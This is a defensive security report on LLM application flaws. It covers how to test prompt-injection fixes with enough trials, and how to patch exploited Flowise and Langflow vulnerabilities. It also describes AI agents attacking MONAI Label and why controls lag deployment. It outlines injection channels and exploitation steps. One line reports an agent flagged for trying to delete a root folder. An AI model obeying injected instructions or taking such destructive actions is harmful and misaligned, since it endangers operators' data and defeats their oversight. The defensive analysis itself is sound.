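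1. **Write down the cause.** "The staff page loads images from any server" is a cause. "An attachment contained hostile instructions" describes one attack. If the repair only blocks the reported attachment, the cause is still there.
2. **Run the original attack on the old version.** If it no longer works there, the test may contain a mistake or the model may have changed, so its failure on the new version would prove nothing.
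3. **Test the cause directly.** Ask the assistant to show an image from the test server, without any injection. Then try other ways of writing the image, and other parts of the product that display answers.
4. **Vary the attack.** Change the wording, and move the text from the attachment to a ticket and a forum post.
5. **Try the other channels.** An attacker who can't use images may still be able to use links, email replies or forum posts.
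6. **Repeat every test whose result depends on the model or on timing.**
7. **Check ordinary work.** Staff should still see the product diagrams they need, and harmless tickets should still get through.
8. **Save the tests and run them again after every change to the model or the product.** The Git flaw in Claude Code came back two months after its discovery, although Anthropic had fixed it.

If an attack fails in all 100 trials after a repair, its true success rate may still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. An attack that succeeds with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^100 chance of failing 100 times in a row, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who sent another 100 tickets would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

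If no attack succeeds in a set of trials, the upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Lowering that limit to 1% therefore takes 300 trials without a successful attack. Even multi-CaMeL's 949 such trials are consistent with a success rate of up to 0.4%, by the slightly stricter method that Peters-Gill and colleagues used.

Fewer trials are enough to show that a repair has made some difference. The support-desk attack originally worked in 7 of 50 attempts, or 14%. If that were still the true rate, all 50 attempts in a new test would fail less than one time in a thousand. Fifty failures in a row are therefore strong evidence of an improvement, although the attack could still be working about 6% of the time.

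Results from small samples are just as uncertain when some attacks succeed. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) used 24 samples per setting to test a small model, which left a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points. In a test of that size, a fix that appeared to cut the success rate from 50% to 35% might have had no effect.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what an attacker will do, but sending the same email 100 times doesn't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks got through 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The reported 63% suggests that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Testers therefore learn more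 from ten attempts in each of ten situations than from 100 attempts in one.

Test results from one part of a product may not apply to another. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when the model operated a graphical interface, the attacker succeeded at least once in 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on.

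Stopping a test early can also mislead. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran campaigns of 500 rounds in which an automated attacker tried to make chatbots leak information. The strongest defenses that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed, so a tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have approved them. When the output was filtered, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

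Repeating the same test matters less when ordinary software enforces the fix. A browser that blocks images from outside servers will do so every time, so the tester's time is better spent looking for requests the rule doesn't cover, such as those for fonts, previews or content on trusted servers.

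## Getting fixes installed before attackers use the flaw

When Flowise or Langflow publishes a fix, each server stays vulnerable until its operator installs the new version. Attackers also read the advisories. They tried to exploit one Langflow flaw about 20 hours after its advisory appeared, while the first recorded attempt on another came five months after its advisory.

### Finding the servers and hearing about the flaw

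Customers use the appliance company's spare-parts chatbot every day, so the company knows about the Flowise server behind it, but it may not know about the copy that an analyst started last spring to try out an idea. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) points out that data science teams run many Langflow servers and may not install updates as regularly as the people who run production systems.

To find forgotten copies, the company can search its computers and cloud accounts for Flowise and Langflow packages and container images, and scan its internet addresses from outside its network. It can also list the API keys it has issued for language models and ask each owner where the key is used. A key nobody can account for may be on a forgotten server.

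Some vulnerable software is installed as part of other software. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in early September 2026 CISA added a flaw in Starlette, a Python framework for web services, to its KEV catalog. Langflow uses a framework called FastAPI, which relies on Starlette. Langflow operators therefore have Starlette without having chosen it, and would miss it if they searched only for product names.

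The project's own advisories are usually the earliest warning, and Langflow operators should also follow IBM's bulletins, but both can appear after the fix is released. Langflow 1.13.0 came out on October 22, 2026, six days before IBM described the four flaws it fixed. Operators who upgrade only for security reasons had no reason to install it during those six days, while those who install every release promptly were already protected from the four flaws when IBM described them.

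People put off upgrades partly because they can break a working application. For example, version 1.13.0 turned off automatic login, so anyone who had never set a password could lose access. The Hacker News advises operators to back up the database, the secret key and uploaded files before upgrading, and to keep the persistent data (files stored outside the container) when replacing a Docker container. The operator can then test the most important workflows by running the new version on a copy of the database. This test installation should not have access to real services, or a workflow that emails customers might email them twice.

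### Six months' warning for Flowise

Flowise fixed CVE-2025-59528, the flaw in how it read MCP settings, in September 2025. *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* (Paganini, 2026) reports that VulnCheck first saw attacks on it in April 2026, all from a single Starlink address.

VulnCheck also counted 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise servers on the public internet. That count covers every version, so the number of vulnerable servers is unknown. If one server in ten was out of date, attackers had 1,200 to 1,500 possible targets. The API token requirement in version 3.0.5 would have protected some of them, although many older servers may have had no login at all.

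VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon said defenders had time to patch, which is fair to say of operators who knew they were running Flowise servers. They also had reason to upgrade because attackers had already exploited two other Flowise flaws, CVE-2025-8943 and CVE-2025-26319.

### A stolen key that still works after the upgrade

CVE-2026-33497, the path traversal flaw in Langflow's profile pictures, also seemed quiet for months. CrowdSec gives these dates, all in 2026:

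| Date | Event | Days since the advisory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 20 | GitHub publishes the advisory, with a working demonstration | 0 |
| April 14 | Langflow 1.9.0 strengthens the repair | 25 |
| July 13 | Nuclei, a widely used scanning tool, gains a public test for the flaw | 115 |
| August 3 | CrowdSec starts looking for attempts | 136 |
| August 19 | CrowdSec sees the first attempt | 152 |
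| August 28 | Attempts peak, from 72 sources in one day | 161 |

The first recorded attempt came 152 days after the advisory and 37 days after the public test.

Langflow shows profile pictures on its login page, so the code that serves them has to work without a login. That code did not check that the requested file was inside the pictures folder, so a visitor could read the key that signs Langflow's login tokens.

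Langflow accepts any token with a correct signature, so someone who has the signing key can create an administrator token without knowing a password. Forged tokens keep working after an upgrade until the operator replaces the key.

The first fix, in version 1.7.1, rejected the notation for moving up a folder and checked that the file's full path began with the permitted folder's path. That check can wrongly accept a file from a neighboring folder with a similar name, because "pictures-old" also begins with "pictures". Version 1.9.0 validates the names in the request and tests whether the file is inside the permitted folder. CrowdSec presents the change as a lesson for people who audit their own code, but still lists 1.7.1 as the version that fixed the flaw.

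CrowdSec can't confirm that any of these attempts succeeded, and the 275 addresses it counted may belong to very few attackers. Of the 251 addresses for which CrowdSec had details, 157 were in Amazon's Dublin data centers, where one person can rent many machines.

Most of the activity fell within four days, and it had largely stopped by August 30. CrowdSec thinks this looks like someone collecting keys to use later. A researcher surveying the internet might produce a similar burst, but an operator can't tell the difference and should assume it was an attacker. If a server was reachable and ran a version before 1.7.1, its key needs replacing even if nothing has happened since.

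### Twenty hours for CVE-2026-33017

GitHub published the advisory for another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33017, at 20:05 UTC on March 17, 2026. The endpoint for building Langflow's public workflows accepted new code without a login and ran it without a sandbox, so an attacker could take over the server with a single request.

Sysdig set up decoy Langflow servers with several cloud providers within hours of the advisory. The first attack came 19 hours and 59 minutes after the advisory was published. Sysdig knew of no public exploit code at the time, but the advisory identified the vulnerable endpoint and described how attackers could inject code.

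Between 16:04 and 16:39, four internet addresses sent the same short command to check whether the attack worked. The requests were labeled as coming from Nuclei, although its public collection had no test for this flaw yet. Sysdig suspects that one person wrote a private test and ran it from several machines.

Other attackers used their own scripts. One listed the server's environment variables, where operators often keep API keys and database passwords, then searched for databases and settings files and read the files that held secrets. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) puts the first successful data theft just before the 25-hour mark. This is good evidence of what the attackers wanted, but because the servers were decoys, it doesn't show how much real operators lost.

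Operators who wanted to upgrade Langflow had to either install a development build or wait for a stable release. BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* told them to install the development build 1.9.0.dev8 or a later version. The stable version, 1.9.0, came out on April 14, 28 days after the advisory.

CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on March 25 and set a deadline of April 8, according to GCVE (2026). If no earlier stable release contained the fix, a federal agency could meet that deadline only by running a development build, blocking the vulnerable address or taking Langflow offline. Sysdig recommended blocking the address or turning off public workflows until a patched version was available. For most operators, that was probably safer than running a development build in production.

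### Why attackers use some flaws sooner

| Flaw | First recorded attempt | Login needed | Result of a successful request | Public demonstration before the first attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowise CVE-2025-59528 | More than six months after publication | API token on 3.0.5 | Attacker's code runs | Yes |
| Langflow CVE-2026-33497 | 152 days after the advisory | No | Attacker reads a file | Yes |
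| Langflow CVE-2026-33017 | 20 hours after the advisory | No | Attacker's code runs | None known |

Attackers used CVE-2026-33017 sooner than CVE-2026-33497, most likely because it gives them control of the Langflow server in one step, while CVE-2026-33497 gives them a key that they still have to use. The product's popularity can't explain the difference, because both flaws are in Langflow and their advisories appeared three days apart. A public demonstration doesn't explain it either, because CVE-2026-33497 had one. The Flowise flaw also gives control of the server, but its token requirement makes it harder to exploit on thousands of servers at once.

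Part of the difference may come from when each company started looking for attacks. Sysdig had decoys running within hours, whereas CrowdSec's detection rule went live 136 days after the advisory, so attackers may have started using CVE-2026-33497 much sooner than 152 days.

Sysdig sees its 20 hours as part of a wider trend. It cites figures from the Zero Day Clock project, in which the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to a few hours in 2024. Attackers can clearly be very fast, though not with every flaw, and these figures probably exaggerate the change. Slow cases from 2018 have had years to appear in the data, but a 2024 flaw that attackers first exploit in 2027 isn't in the 2024 median yet.

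Sysdig also reports that organizations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch. An organization that took 20 days to patch CVE-2026-33017 would have been exposed for 19 days after the first attack. If it took as long to patch CVE-2026-33497, it would have finished more than four months before the first recorded attempt to exploit that flaw.

Operators have to decide how quickly to act without knowing when attacks will start. If an attacker can run code without logging in, the operator should disconnect the server from the internet the same day. A flaw that requires an account, or exposes only files without secrets, can usually wait a few days. The Langflow picture flaw is urgent even though it only lets attackers read files, because one of those files lets them become the administrator.

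### AI tools in the KEV catalog

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* tells organizations to use the list as one input when they set priorities. By late November 2026 it included flaws in several AI tools and in software they depend on:

| Product | What it does | Known entries | Latest known addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Langflow | Workflow builder | Six as of October 30 | August 2026 |
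| LiteLLM | Gives applications one way to call models from many companies | At least two | September 2026 |
| Kestra | Runs and schedules automated workflows | At least one | September 2026 |
| Starlette | Python framework for web services | At least one | September 2026 |
| MONAI Label | Helps people label medical images | At least one | November 23, 2026 |

The newest of the six Langflow entries is CVE-2026-9198, the combination of automatic login and code submission. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected. The LiteLLM entries include CVE-2026-42271, a command injection flaw with a score of 8.7, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities*. A LiteLLM server often holds keys for several model providers, so one break-in can expose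 all of them.

CISA's list is incomplete. Arghire (2026) reported in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* that by September 1, attackers were also exploiting CVE-2026-0768, another Langflow flaw that lets strangers run code. Two months later, the newest Langflow entry was still the August one, so CISA had apparently added neither this flaw nor the profile-picture flaw. News reports can also confuse the catalog with other lists. Condon labeled the Flowise attacks "KEV", which was VulnCheck's own tag and not a CISA listing.

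Operators who wait for CISA to list a flaw may act too late. CISA listed CVE-2026-33017 a week after Sysdig saw the first attack. That was quick for an official process, but the most thorough attacker on Sysdig's decoys had started copying secrets less than five hours after the first probe.

The catalog also has little information on what attackers stole. Its entry for CVE-2026-33017 lists the product, the type of flaw and the deadline, and gives the flaw's use in ransomware attacks as "Unknown". Sysdig's decoys are better evidence and suggest that an operator should worry first about keys and passwords.

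### Attacks run by AI agents

MONAI Label entered the catalog because AI agents had attacked it. Universities and hospitals run it on their own servers, much as companies run Flowise, though it isn't an LLM application. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) summarizes what Amazon's security staff reported about a campaign that began on September 8, 2026 and lasted about 48 hours. A suspected China-linked attacker gave agents a list of internet addresses at East Asian universities and told them to take control of the machines.

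On one target, the agents found a previously unknown path traversal flaw in MONAI Label and exploited it in about 11 minutes to write files to the server. In a later session, they used it to gain full control. The attacker then gave the agents a route into the network of a second university, which ran the same software, and directed them to other machines there.

A person still chose the targets and provided that route, but did not choose each step. The agents also tried and failed to guess their way into a database server at one university and a GPU server at another.

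CISA listed the flaw 76 days after the campaign began. The first attack came before anyone had reported the flaw or published a fix, so installing updates quickly could not have stopped it, but keeping MONAI Label off the public internet probably would have.

On November 24, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described a wider pattern of AI-assisted attacks. The UK agency had seen "a marked rise" in them since September, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were using agent tools built for authorized security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for further work.

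Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of November 3, vendors were fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI tools would increase attacks on systems without security fixes by 2027.

The NCSC said the weaknesses were not new and good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its examples were a forgotten key and an unprotected interface, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can now find in minutes. Langflow's automatic login as superuser is this kind of weakness.

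The statement is encouraging, but it covers only attacks that somebody noticed. The NCSC says that current agent tools are noisy and easy to detect, and that future ones may be quieter. The MONAI Label attack also shows that good practice has to include limiting what strangers can reach, because some flaws have no patch.

On December 1 the NCSC gave more urgent advice after two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, in which nobody had planted a flaw. The NCSC told organizations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A small company may struggle to test and install every patch that fast. Exposing less is easier and gives the company more time to upgrade properly.

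### The first day after an advisory

Suppose an advisory appears for a flaw in Flowise or Langflow that lets strangers run code. The times below are targets for a company with a handful of servers. A larger company would need several people working at once to meet them.

1. **First half hour: decide how urgent it is.** Find the affected versions, whether the attack needs a login, what an attacker gains and whether a stable fix exists. Don't wait for a KEV entry.
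2. **First hour: cut off access.** Block the public from every copy the company can find, including old prototypes. If part of the service has to stay up, block the vulnerable address and put a separate login in front of the rest. The appliance company can turn off its spare-parts chatbot and let customers telephone for a day. Block outgoing connections that the server doesn't need, since an attacker may already be inside.
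3. **Before changing the server: save the evidence.** Copy the logs and, if possible, the whole disk to another machine. Replacing a container can destroy the only record of what an attacker did.
4. **By midday: look for signs of an attack.** Search back to at least the advisory's date for requests to the vulnerable address, unexpected commands, reads of settings files and connections to unfamiliar servers. Check for unknown accounts, new API keys and altered workflows. If there are signs of theft, cancel the exposed keys immediately, even if some workflows stop.
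5. **Afternoon: upgrade.** Back up the data, test the new version on a copy, then install it. If an attacker may have run code, build a new server from a clean image and move only checked data to it, because an upgrade doesn't remove programs that an attacker has installed. If no stable fix exists, keep the server offline or the vulnerable address blocked.
6. **After the upgrade: replace the keys.** An attacker could steal new keys too if the operator installed them on a server that was still vulnerable. Create new keys for models, databases and connected services, and cancel the old ones with each provider, because deleting a key from Flowise or Langflow doesn't stop it working elsewhere. Replace the signing key where the flaw could have exposed it, which signs everyone out. Mark older backups as well, since restoring one could bring the stolen key back into use.
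7. **Before reopening: test from outside.** Confirm the running version, check that an old key and an old login token no longer work, and open the address in a private browser window. Restore only the access that people need. The spare-parts chatbot has to be public, but the editor behind it doesn't.

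## Why security controls lag behind deployment

Keeping an editor off the public internet and giving a token only the access it needs are old precautions, but many companies deploy AI products without them. The usual explanations are pressure to ship first, default settings suited to demonstrations, prototypes that become production systems, features added faster than anyone can review them, unclear ownership, and a weakness in the models that no control fully removes. Each leads to different predictions, so the evidence can partly distinguish between them.

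### What companies say about their controls

Surveys differ on whether controls are improving. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consulting firm Accenture, reports that 64% of organizations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 804 respondents were executives, academics, and civil-society and public-sector leaders from 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* (2026).

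IBM's annual breach-cost reports are less encouraging. The Ponemon Institute, a research company, interviews people at about 600 organizations that have had a data breach, and IBM sponsors and publishes the results. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) compares the last two reports:

| Share of breached organizations | 2025 report | 2026 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI policy in place | 37% | 32% |
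| AI policy still in development | 22% | 33% |
| No AI policy | 41% | 35% |
| Strict approval process for deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Attack tests on AI systems | 22% | 25% |
| Security incident involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |

The audit figures may not be comparable. IBM (2025) reported that 34% of organizations *with a policy* ran such audits, which would be about 13% of the whole sample (34% × 37%). If the 2026 figure covers every organization, audits may have become more common. Some other rows could have the same problem.

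The findings of the two surveys can both be true. A company can adopt an assessment process without limiting who may use the tool afterward, and IBM's sample includes only companies that had already suffered an attack or accident.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 40% of organizations used access controls on AI models and data. Among organizations that had a breach of an AI model or application, 92% lacked proper controls. If both figures describe the same controls, only 8% of the organizations with an AI breach had them, compared with nearly half of the others. People probably judge their controls more harshly after a breach, so hindsight may explain some of the difference.

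The closest figure for how many organizations keep an inventory of their AI tools is the 29% that regularly look for unapproved ones. The rest may find them in other ways, such as through network records.

All of these surveys rely on unverified answers. A respondent who reports an assessment process may mean a thorough test or a form that nobody reads. ComplexDiscovery notes that Ponemon draws a different sample each year, doesn't treat it as statistically representative, and thinks it leans toward organizations with mature security programs. IBM also sells the kind of security products that the findings support buying. The main limitation is that the percentages show which controls are missing but not why.

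### Deadlines, habits and ownership

If deadlines are the main reason controls lag, we would expect developers to know about the risks but put off dealing with them. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this from interviews with 35 IBM developers who build agents. Ten worried about new ways to attack or damage the systems their agents connect to. One described an agent that the company's security team had flagged for trying to find and delete a root folder, the top-level folder containing everything else.

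The developers prioritized risks that could hurt the product's performance or adoption, or keep it from meeting a client's needs. They were more hesitant about safeguards that would delay the product, make it less useful or fall outside what they saw as their job. All 35 worked for one company and had already tried to address such risks, so other developers may do less.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) suggests that deadlines are less important. Of the 14 developers it observed using AI coding assistants, 12 mentioned no security requirements in their first prompts, although no real product depended on the work. One participant blamed executives who push AI "without understanding the problems and vulnerabilities". Another said the result would not have been good enough in an actual job. The researchers could not tell whether the low stakes, time pressure or something about working with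 AI explained the omission. Neither study compared teams with tight and loose deadlines, which would be a better test.

When ownership is unclear, repairs that need several teams to agree are likely to be slow. Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak, for example, and spent part of that time finding and briefing the right teams. In IBM's 2026 survey, only 19% of organizations said their AI governance and security teams coordinated their work. Some of the other 81% may also coordinate, since respondents could choose several answers and may not have selected every one that applied.

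Sometimes nobody on the developer's side takes responsibility for security. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers often leave it to the model, through vague prompt instructions, or to users who can't fully assess the risk. The dispute over trust prompts in coding assistants was partly about this.

Managers may also not know how slow repairs are. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests (authorized attacks on a customer's systems), commissioned a survey of 450 security professionals for its 2026 report. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports 57% of senior executives believed their organization consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the people doing the repairs agreed.

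Divided ownership explains less about the flaws in Flowise and Langflow, because in open source projects the same few developers often write both a feature and its security check. Better coordination between departments would not have helped them find the dangerous functions their blocklists had missed.

### Defaults and forgotten prototypes

The effect of defaults is easier to measure, because researchers can scan the internet and count the servers that don't require a login. Karl, Musch and colleagues did this in June 2021 for 18 applications, none of them built on language models (*No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, 2022). Marr did it for AI tools on behalf of the security company Intruder (*From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*), and The Hacker News published the findings in May 2026.

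| Product | What it does | Protected by default | Reachable copies open to anyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kubernetes | Manages containers on many machines | Yes | 0.1% of 706,235 |
| Docker | Runs programs in containers | No | 73.6% of 893 |
| Hadoop | Processes large data sets | No | 60.2% of 923 |
| Jupyter Notebook | Runs code inside documents | Since December 2016 | 3.3% of 9,549 |
| Zeppelin | Runs code inside documents | No | 7.9% of 1,033 |
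| Open WebUI | Provides a chat page for models | Yes | About 0.2% of 12,000 |
| Ollama | Runs models on a user's own machine | No | About 31% of 5,200 |
| Flowise | Workflow builder | Since version 3.0.1 | About 3% of 2,650 |
| Langflow | Workflow builder | No, at the time | About 8% of 300 |

The top five rows come from Karl and colleagues and the others from Marr. The differences between Kubernetes and Docker, and between Open WebUI and Ollama, fit the explanation. They probably overstate the effect of the default, because different people run these products for different purposes. Jupyter Notebook and Zeppelin do similar jobs, and the one that is unprotected by default has only about twice as many open copies.

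Jupyter Notebook also shows that a safe default doesn't protect everyone. Many of its open copies ran versions released shortly after the password became standard, so someone had turned it off. Karl and colleagues found complaints from users who could no longer open their notebooks, and a widely read answer explaining how to remove the password.

Langflow fits this pattern less well. Automatic login was on by default when Marr scanned, so most reachable copies should have been open, but Marr counted only 25 open copies out of more than 300. The operators may have changed the setting or put another login in front of it. The scan may also have missed servers that sign visitors in automatically.

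If prototypes often become production systems, some servers should look like fresh installations but handle real work. Marr found many servers that seemed freshly installed and required no login. Marr also sent a one-word greeting to the open Ollama servers, and some replies suggested that the servers sending them handled health questions or managed a company's cloud services.

Karl and colleagues followed 4,221 open servers for four weeks, and more than half were still open at the end. Another 43.2% had gone offline or behind a firewall, and only 3.2% had stayed online and gained protection. That pattern fits trial installations that people forget or eventually switch off. But a scan can't show how a server started, so the share that began as trials is unknown.

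### New features and the models themselves

If features ship faster than teams can review them, flaws should appear in recent additions, and old approvals should become unreliable. The growth of Copilot's exfiltration channels fits this well. Kraishan's finding also fits: MCP servers whose descriptions or destinations had changed without a new identifier had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity weakness. The changes may not be the cause, because larger projects probably change more often and also give a scanner more code to search.

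Many companies would miss changes to the AI tools they use. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 40% of organizations reviewed their AI tools periodically, 24% did so only once, and the rest had no review process. A single review of Copilot in early 2025 could not have covered the HTML preview that Microsoft added later.

A vendor could review every feature and still ship an assistant that sometimes follows a stranger's instructions. If this weakness is what delays repairs, we would expect companies to fix the ordinary flaws in AI products fairly quickly but leave the flaws it causes open.

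Cobalt's figures are roughly consistent with that. Its testers rated 32% of their findings in AI products as high risk, compared with 12% across all products. Customers had fixed only 38% of those high-risk AI findings, the lowest share for any type of application. Cobalt's *State of LLM Application Security Report*, which uses older data from 2022 to 2025, found that customers took an average of 19 days to fix the serious findings they did fix, and concludes that they were fixing the easiest ones. Cobalt's technology chief blames the low repair rate mainly on problems inside the models, which customers often can't fix themselves.

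But the repair rate may have improved, since Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* put it at 21% a year earlier. If both figures count the same kind of flaw, many of the open findings must have been repairable. IBM's 2026 survey also traced AI incidents to familiar causes, including compromised connections to other software, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services.

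The models' weakness explains the repeated leaks from Copilot much better than it explains a server without a login. For self-hosted tools, the best-supported explanation is their default settings. For hosted assistants, new features and the models' weakness together explain most of what researchers found. Pressure to ship may contribute to several of these causes, but no study has measured its effect directly.

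### Comparison with other young software

New software was being deployed insecurely before LLM applications existed. *SoK* (2016), a review of how protocol designs go wrong in use, reports that more than 40,000 MongoDB databases were open to the internet on one day in February 2015, when MongoDB was still fairly new. *NoSQL security* (2022) later tested several kinds of database and found that those requiring a login by default mostly did better.

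Age alone doesn't fix the problem. Hadoop was about 15 years old when Karl and colleagues found that 60% of its reachable copies were open, and recent versions were open about as often as old ones.

Marr calls AI infrastructure the most vulnerable software Intruder has ever investigated, but gives no figures for the other software. The share of Ollama servers open without a login was less than half that of Docker in 2021 and about half that of Hadoop. The scans aren't strictly comparable, because Karl and colleagues covered nearly the whole public internet, while Marr chose servers whose names suggested AI. Still, the scans give little support to the idea that AI tools are worse than all other software at requiring logins.

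Another comparison is more favorable to AI projects. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that developers had fixed 68.9% of the vulnerabilities in the outside packages LLM projects use before disclosure. They fixed most of the rest afterward, with a median delay of 25 days. Shifat and colleagues cite an earlier study of 698 Python packages in which more than half of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed at disclosure. The two studies cover different periods, so the difference may reflect a general improvement over time.

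The median vulnerability in the LLM study had been in its package for 56 months before disclosure, so a typical one predates ChatGPT. LLM projects inherited these flaws from older software rather than introducing them through rushed AI development.

Extra scrutiny probably explains part of the growth in reports, and it may also affect their severity. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, 21 of the 24 flaws were rated high or critical, but the study advises caution because the sample is small and depends on what people disclosed. Cobalt's severity figures are less affected by this problem because its testers examine what customers pay them to examine. According to Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), high-risk findings have been 2.7 times as common in AI products for two years running. However, Cobalt's own testers assign the ratings, and the company benefits if customers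 worry about AI.

At least one large vendor has not slowed down despite the flood of reports. *SoK* (2026), a November review of AI in vulnerability research, found that Google fixed Chrome vulnerabilities reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Most of the vulnerabilities that researchers reported in bulk remained unfixed, so smaller projects may be struggling. The review also found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack, which conflicts with the steep fall that Sysdig cites from the Zero Day Clock.

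Vendors can best justify releasing early when they host the product, because they can fix a flaw for all customers at once. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed EchoLeak before the flaw affected any customers. The justification is much weaker for self-hosted tools such as Langflow, because users have to install the fixes themselves.

Delaying deployment also has drawbacks. ComplexDiscovery reports that breaches cost an average of $4 million at organizations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work, compared with $5.93 million at those that used none. Better-run companies may be good at both using AI and limiting breach losses, but a company that postponed every AI product could lose some protection. Lee and colleagues also found that developers often made agents safer by giving them less freedom, which made them less useful.

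Weak security can slow adoption. Adir Gruss, whose company found EchoLeak and sold protections for agents, said in 2025 that large companies were "just experimenting" with agents because they were afraid of such attacks. In Cobalt's 2026 survey, 61% of security professionals wanted a pause to strengthen their defenses, up from 48% the year before. Yet 97% said their organizations were adding AI to their products.

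### What could shorten the lag

The evidence is strongest for secure defaults, which work even for operators who never read the documentation. They work better if they are hard to undo. Karl and colleagues found two control panels that set a password during installation and offered no way to remove it. A workflow builder could keep its quick demonstration mode but accept connections only from the same computer until the user sets a password.

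Security scanners don't reliably catch missing protections. Karl and colleagues tried two leading commercial scanners on their 18 unprotected applications, and one detected five of the problems while the other detected three. Installing updates doesn't help either when the product is designed to work without a login.

Large customers could use purchasing requirements to put pressure on vendors. SecurityBrief Asia's *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (2026) reports that 75% of organizations in Cobalt's survey ranked third-party software as a top risk, but 86% deployed vendors' tools without proof of security testing. Most buyers, then, are not asking for evidence they have reason to want. Nobody has shown how much safer products become when buyers do ask, and a vendor could satisfy them with an old test. A buyer should at least ask when the test took place, which features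 it covered, and whether the vendor will give notice before adding a feature that can read company data or contact outside servers. A small company like the appliance seller may have too little bargaining power to insist on these answers and advance notice, but it can still choose a product whose vendor already provides them.

The main argument for liability is about incentives. Regulatory compliance was one reason the developers in Lee and colleagues' study took a risk seriously, so a legal duty might lead them to give safeguards higher priority. At present, the company that uses a tool can bear the cost. In IBM's survey, the breached organization paid a regulatory fine in about one in five incidents involving unapproved AI. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will put more duties on manufacturers, but most of these duties have not taken effect, so there are no results to judge yet.

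A liability rule would also have to distinguish between kinds of flaw. A vendor can reasonably be held liable for shipping a server that gives strangers administrator access. But no vendor can guarantee that a model will never follow an injected instruction, so punishing every successful injection would mainly discourage useful products. A fairer rule would consider whether the vendor had limited what an injection could reach, which would also encourage the most durable fixes.

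Reviewing each new feature before it gains access to private data would address the pattern in Copilot most directly. The review can be short. For example, a simple channel check on the files Copilot creates could have found ReLeak's file channel before release.

No published trial compares vendors that do this with vendors that don't. In the nearest evidence, Cobalt found that organizations with continuous testing programs were 4.5 times as likely to resolve critical findings within three days as those that tested occasionally or only for compliance. Cobalt sells such programs, and companies that buy them may already be better organized. But reviewing one feature takes little work compared with an eight-month repair like CoSnitch's, and if the result is bad, the vendor can leave the feature off for users with sensitive data while everyone else tries it.
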